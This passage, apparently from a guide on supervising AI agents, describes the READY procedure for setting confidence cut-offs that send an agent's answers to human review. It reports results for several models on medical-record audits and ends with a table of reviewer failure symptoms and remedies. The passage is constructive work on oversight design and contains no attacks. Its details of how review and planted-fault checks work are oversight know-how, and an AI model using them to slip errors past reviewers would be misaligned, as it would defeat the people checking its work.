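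Some firms would rather fix a success rate and ask how much human review it takes to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, most of them at the data company Scale AI, offer a procedure for this called READY. An agent works through a set of past cases and states its confidence in each answer. The firm chooses a confidence cut-off, accepts the answers above it and sends the rest to people. The success rate of the whole arrangement is

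(share accepted × share of those that are right) + (share reviewed × share of those that people get right)

READY uses half the cases to find the cut-off that reaches the target success rate with the least review, then tests that cut-off, unchanged, on the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its success rate in the second half is at least the target.

The researchers tested this on 750 audits of patient records, such as deciding whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On the half of the audits used to choose the cut-offs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right on its own and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from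 its wrong ones.

Testing on new cases made a large difference. Another model, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% with 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it did not qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%. Across the targets and models tried, 46% of arrangements qualified when the researchers chose the cut-off to just meet the target, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher.

Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the cases. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, and calculated how low that figure could fall before an arrangement stopped qualifying. The limit was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A firm can measure its own reviewers' accuracy through sampling and planted faults, but it should test them on the kind of cases they will be sent, which may be harder than average.

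A target also has to suit the payoffs. About 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers accepted without review were wrong. If those answers had been migration plans, accepting them would have lost the firm an average of 63 each, and rejecting them all would have been better. READY allows an extra limit on losses, but the 76% target counts every error equally.

The firm has to run the cases again when the agent changes, but it can reuse its existing results if only the target or the cost of review changes.

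### Reading the symptoms

The same symptom can have several causes, so a firm should make one change at a time and check the result on new plans. For example, misses can increase during a session because of tiredness or learning, but *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* suggests a third explanation, that people disengage more often when there is seldom anything to find.

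| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals bunched in one part of the plan | The summary leaves out a detail that decides verdicts | Add the detail, then draw a new sample |
| Reading time that ignores the stakes | Fixed time slots, or reviewers who don't know the payoffs | Show the payoffs with each plan and allow more time for costly ones |
| Approvals that never vary | Flaws too rare to justify reading, or no reward for finding them | Check the flaw rate by sampling. If it justifies reading, reward catches; if not, approve unread and keep sampling |
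| Many sound plans rejected | Reviewers overestimate the flaw rate, perhaps because of planting | Show the real rate, plant less and recheck rejected plans |
| Planted faults caught but real ones missed | The planted faults are easy to recognise | Copy faults from old flawed plans and retire those that everyone catches |
| Better results when colleagues run the test | Reviewers recognise the test or hear about it beforehand | Have outsiders plant the faults |
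| More misses late in a session | Tiredness, wandering attention, or a falling estimate of the flaw rate | Try a break. If it doesn't help, show the record of past flaws |
| Heavy review with little gain in reliability | The agent's confidence doesn't reflect its errors | Choose plans for review by type and stakes instead |
| Reversals that jump after an update | The new version makes different mistakes | Discount the old record and start a new sample |
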